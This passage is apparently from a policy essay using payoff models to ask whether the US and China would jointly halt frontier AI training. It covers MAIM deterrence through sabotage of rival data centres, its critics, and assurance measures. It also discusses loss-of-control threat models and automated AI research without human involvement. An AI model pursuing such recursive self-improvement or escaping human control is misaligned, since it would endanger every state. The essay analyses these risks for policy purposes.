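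Let q be the chance, in Arden's view, that Boral will stop. If Arden stops, it can expect qR + (1 − q)S. If it continues, it can expect qT + (1 − q)P. Stopping is therefore better when

q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S)

If R is greater than T and P is greater than S, this rearranges to

q > (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

Arden loses P − S by stopping if Boral continues, and gains R − T by stopping if Boral stops too. With the numbers above, q must exceed 4 / (4 + 2), or 67%. In this situation, which economists call an assurance game, Arden could prefer a joint halt to every other outcome and still keep training because it thought the chance of Boral stopping was only 60%. If Boral reasoned the same way, each would get 4 when it could have had 10.

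Now suppose that being the only state to continue is worth 12 to Arden. Continuing then gives Arden 12 instead of 10 if Boral stops, and 4 instead of 0 if Boral continues. Arden does better by continuing either way, so it would continue even if it had perfect proof that Boral had stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and there are two ways out of it.

A penalty would lower T, Arden's payoff from continuing while Boral stops. If inspectors catch half of all breaches and Arden loses 6 when caught, the expected penalty is 3 and T falls from 12 to 9. The penalty applies only if Boral has stopped, since Boral would be unlikely to punish Arden for something it was doing itself. Arden's payoffs would also change if it came to believe that large training runs in either country carry an extra risk to both, with an expected loss of 6. That would lower T, P and S by 6 each and leave R, the payoff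 when both stop, unchanged.

| Situation | R | T | P | S | Chance of Boral stopping that Arden needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 67% |
| A shorter halt, so stopping alone costs less | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| A bigger prize for continuing alone | 10 | 12 | 4 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| The bigger prize, with a penalty | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 80% |
| The bigger prize, with a greater shared danger | 10 | 6 | −2 | −6 | 50% |

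In the last row, if Boral continues, Arden faces the shared danger whether or not it stops, so P − S is still 4. Fear of a disaster therefore gives Arden a reason to join a halt, but no reason to stop alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which waiting is assumed never to make a catastrophe less likely, and finds that a worse catastrophe then makes neither state more cautious. The result depends on that assumption, which a working halt would make false.

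*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game between two states, one of which is ahead. It assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and varies the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the harm a catastrophe would do and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build such a system. If a catastrophe would be severe enough, both states pause whatever the other does. If it would be somewhat less severe, each will pause if it trusts the other to. If it would be less severe still, both race, most readily when they are nearly level. In a fourth case, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

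A simplified calculation with their figures shows how much the gap between winning and coming second matters. If a safe win is worth 1, and a state would win by racing but get nothing by pausing, then racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. The state will therefore race unless C is more than about 5.7. If coming second were worth 0.3, the state would pause once C passed about 3.7.

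Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited today but growing as fear of losing control of AI spreads. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper's evidence of growing fear comes largely from researchers and opinion polls, but neither researchers nor the public would decide whether to stop.

### What Washington and Beijing seem to believe

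Bessent's claim in September that "the Chinese won't pause" is a claim about q. An agreement with good inspections could meet that objection, but he has also made claims about the payoffs. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that he told an audience the same month that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI. That makes S disastrous. If S in the first example were −40 instead of 0, Arden would stop only if it were at least 96% sure that Boral would too.

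In June Bessent had told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead. According to 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), he added that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was in front, so it had to stay in front. On this view the lead is valuable in itself, which suggests that T is greater than R. If so, inspections alone would not change his mind.

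President Trump's position looks similar. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that in late September Trump said he did not want an AI safety deal with China. He was also reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he might say much the same things if he would gladly stop if China did but was sure it wouldn't. Negotiators also have a reason to sound less keen on a deal than they are.

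Beijing suspects that limits on AI would preserve the American lead, and Chinese state media interpreted Amodei's warnings that way. The suspicion is reasonable for some kinds of halt. If both countries stop all large training runs, the gap between them stays roughly where it is, which lowers the value of R for China. A fixed cap that American companies had already passed would narrow the gap, because Chinese companies could keep training until they reached it. Washington would then have less to gain from R than Beijing would. Negotiators could therefore change both governments' incentives by choosing between these two limits, even before inspections began.

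The best argument that both would stop is that neither wants to lose control of its own systems or be harmed by the other's. Some evidence suggests that the two governments share this fear. In New York in September, Bessent and He Lifeng discussed rogue AI agents and terrorist use of AI, and Xi has called for AI to stay under human control.

Whether fear is enough to make a side stop depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, and nobody knows either number. In the example with the bigger prize, T exceeds R by only 2. If a disaster would lower Arden's payoff by 1,000, an extra risk of 0.2% from continuing would cancel that advantage. Two officials can both sincerely say they fear loss of control, but if one thinks the risk is one in ten and the other thinks it is one in a million, only the first has a reason to stop.

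### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A government could also try to lower T by threatening to wreck a rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers already face this threat, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

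The argument for restraint is that if one state raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished, covertly if possible and by open attack if necessary. They would do so because every state would be in danger if the racing state lost control of the superintelligence, and that state could dominate all the others if it kept control. Since each government can foresee the sabotage, neither makes the attempt.

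The argument holds only if several things are true. Superintelligence must offer something close to total dominance, and governments must believe this strongly enough to risk a conflict. They must be able to detect a dangerous project early. Sabotage must be much easier than defence. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is, because frontier AI depends on huge, visible data centres. The final stage must also last long enough for a rival to act.

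*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement, as especially worth deterring. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI that does research, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of development would take a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to look after itself. They set out conditions that would make it more stable:

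- Each side tells the other which projects it would regard as threatening, and which steps it would take before resorting to force.
- Neither side fortifies its AI projects against disruption. The 1972 ABM Treaty is the model, since it kept both superpowers vulnerable on purpose.
- Companies build large data centres far from cities.
- Inspections let each side tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.
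- Governments keep large numbers of AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes.

They also reject a voluntary version of something much like a mutual-restraint trigger. Under what they call a "moratorium strategy", the major powers would halt development once tests found a hazardous ability such as hacking. They think this is implausible because armed forces want those abilities and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They write that states would break such a treaty without the threat of force.

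That is a claim that T is greater than R and only a penalty can change this, so it does not rule out a trigger with a penalty attached. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later described deterrence as a natural route to cooperation, because governments under threat would have a reason to accept inspections and enforceable limits.

### The critics, and the replies

Most published criticism of MAIM starts with the red line. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and a rival might find no single step worth fighting over. Schelling illustrated this weakness with the child wading into the water. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay in a series that does not speak for the whole institute, adds that a line at fully automated research comes very late, so a state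 that missed the first few weeks of it might have no time to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without defining how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. They write that if communication fails, early acts of sabotage can show a rival where the line is.

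Altman's work on red lines gives some support to vagueness about punishments, but much less to vagueness about what a rival must not do. Events in 2026 also favoured the critics on this point, as Claude took on a much larger share of Anthropic's research with no obvious day on which a foreign government should have objected. If a state learned where the line was only when somebody attacked its data centre, it might well conclude that a war had begun.

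The second problem is that a government may not see its rival cross the red line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments will find it harder to follow a rival's progress than supporters of MAIM admit. MIRI's essay argues that the case for MAIM is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but a government can't credibly threaten to punish a crossing that it would need those inspections to detect.

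Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since frightened governments will guess about each other's progress whatever doctrine they adopt. But a wrong guess does more harm under a doctrine of acting on such guesses.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would deter a determined state. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, observes that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. In the compliance game, suppose Arden gets 12 (T) if it continues without being sabotaged and 10 (R) if it stops. Suppose also that sabotage succeeds with probability k and, when it does, leaves Arden with 10. Continuing is then worth 12 − 2k, which is more than stopping unless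 sabotage is certain to succeed. If successful sabotage left Arden with only 4, continuing would be worth 12 − 8k, and a 25% chance of success would cancel the advantage of continuing.

Sabotage may do limited harm. According to MIRI's essay, Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games its author had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept advancing, only more slowly. The author concedes that this is a small sample. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if a rival presses on, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so. Slowing the race may be worthwhile, but it would achieve much less than deterrence.

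A threat also has to be believable, and an attack on AI projects inside a nuclear power's territory could start a war that neither side wants. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American nuclear policy as Hendrycks and Khoja but draw the opposite conclusion, that China has a strong reason not to sabotage American AI if the United States might answer a damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. This seems right, because a vague threat that protects the power grid would probably protect a data centre too. The example therefore counts against MAIM at least as much as for it.

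The most serious objection is that MAIM rewards whoever acts first. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival could strike might be permanently safe from sabotage, so each side would have reason to hurry in secret and to attack the other early. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to racing, but sees a similar danger if AI projects become so well defended that only missiles could threaten them.

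Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM rests on preemption rather than retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say that critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation. This answers some objections, such as the difficulty of tracing an attack to its source, but it also gives up most of what made the nuclear standoff calm. For much of the Cold War both superpowers could wait, because their submarines would survive a first strike, whereas a government that waits under MAIM may lose its chance to act.

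MIRI's essay proposes keeping the threat but drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Similarly, Article XII of the institute's draft treaty allows force only after an agreement has made clear to everyone what is forbidden.

### Reassurance from the state in front

A leading state could also try to make its rival less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, asks how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. Such a promise would cover how the United States used AI, and American companies could go on developing it. But it is relevant to a halt because it would raise S for China, since stopping alone is less frightening if the state that continues is unlikely to exploit its lead.

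A promise of this kind is hard to believe. The United States might gain so much power that today's penalties would no longer matter to it, and a future president might not share the aims of the one who made the promise. In the paper's simplest model, a promise works only if an aggressive government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance. Spending money now to show good faith does not help, because an aggressive government would spend the same amount to avoid being attacked while it prepared.

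One fairly ordinary proposal is for Congress to take back more control over the decision to use force, so that a president who broke the promise to stop would face more opposition at home. American law already requires the president to report hostilities within 48 hours and generally to end them within 60 days unless Congress authorizes them. But past administrations have argued that some air strikes were not "hostilities", and an attack with AI-designed weapons could be over in less than a week.

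More ambitiously, the United States could place a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. But according to the paper, a sufficiently powerful United States might take them back.

Its more hopeful argument is that complete trust may be unnecessary. Suppose China rates the harm from war at 30 and the harm from American domination at 100, so that a preventive attack makes sense only if the chance of domination is above 30%. China might think there is a 60% chance that AI can give one country such an advantage, a 70% chance that the United States would get there first, and an 80% chance that it would use the advantage against China. Multiplying these gives about 34%, which is enough to justify an attack. If American promises reduced the last figure to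 50%, the result would fall to 21%, and an attack would no longer make sense even though China still distrusted the United States.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. They are probably right if a rival needs certainty, but the arithmetic suggests that a modest reduction in fear could matter. Reassurance is also limited because it concerns only American intentions. If American companies lost control of a system, the government's sincere wish to leave China alone would not protect anyone.

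In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and protect its own so that an attack would achieve little. Hendrycks and colleagues advise leaving those projects exposed. Which advice is better depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects a long series of uneven advances, with no moment at which one country could disarm the other. In that case, a threat of sabotage adds danger for little benefit. If recursive self-improvement could instead give one country a decisive lead within months, well-protected data centres would frighten its rival much more.

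Mazarr also predicted a run of serious AI incidents, possibly within months, and the break-ins of July 2026 fit that forecast well. The recent pace of progress fits his view less well, though faster progress is not the same as a sudden jump to dominance.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear weapons give both sides a strong reason to hold back because retaliation would fall on whoever attacked. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* puts this in a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attack. A first strike pays only if its prize exceeds

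(I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100, π is 10% and the cost of the attack is negligible, the prize must be worth more than 900 to justify attacking. Doubling the damage doubles that figure to 1,800, so more destructive weapons make an attack less attractive. A state that pushes ahead with AI faces no comparable retaliation. It risks a loss of control that would harm everyone, including states that had held back.

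In the nuclear arms race, a second thousand warheads added little to the first, but many people in government and industry believe that the first country to build superintelligence will stay ahead for good. According to *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), this expectation drives the AI race.

A lead in AI may not let one country dominate its rival. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China was only about six months behind in AI when they wrote, that it could probably steal an American model, and that its nuclear weapons would remain a deterrent. Hendrycks has replied that a short lead in time could become a large lead in ability. If using AI to improve AI made progress ten times as fast, a country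 that started six months early would gain the equivalent of five years of progress at the earlier pace before its rival began.

The more convincingly supporters of MAIM describe what a winner would gain, the more reason they give a government to sabotage its rival, but also to race. A government that doubted those gains would have a lower T, and might then be willing to stop as long as it was assured the other side would too.

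Private companies complicate the comparison further. Governments ordered, paid for and stored nuclear weapons, whereas companies build frontier models and sell access to them. Those companies would lose revenue as well as progress if they stopped. Arden's president could decide to comply and still have to force several reluctant companies to obey. MIRI's essay suggests that private ownership may also make a government more passive. Officials who believe they are in a race can leave it to the companies, and may see interfering as the risky choice.

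Companies can also push for restraint. Stan reports that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called in September for the industry to slow its most advanced work. Asked about executives who wanted regulation, Bessent said, "Well, then they should slow down." But each company is in its own assurance game and may not stop unless the government orders its competitors to stop too.

A foreign government may not care whether a company or the state owns a model. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. If Beijing sees every American laboratory as part of the state, one company's secret training run would look like cheating by the US government, even if the president had ordered the company to stop.
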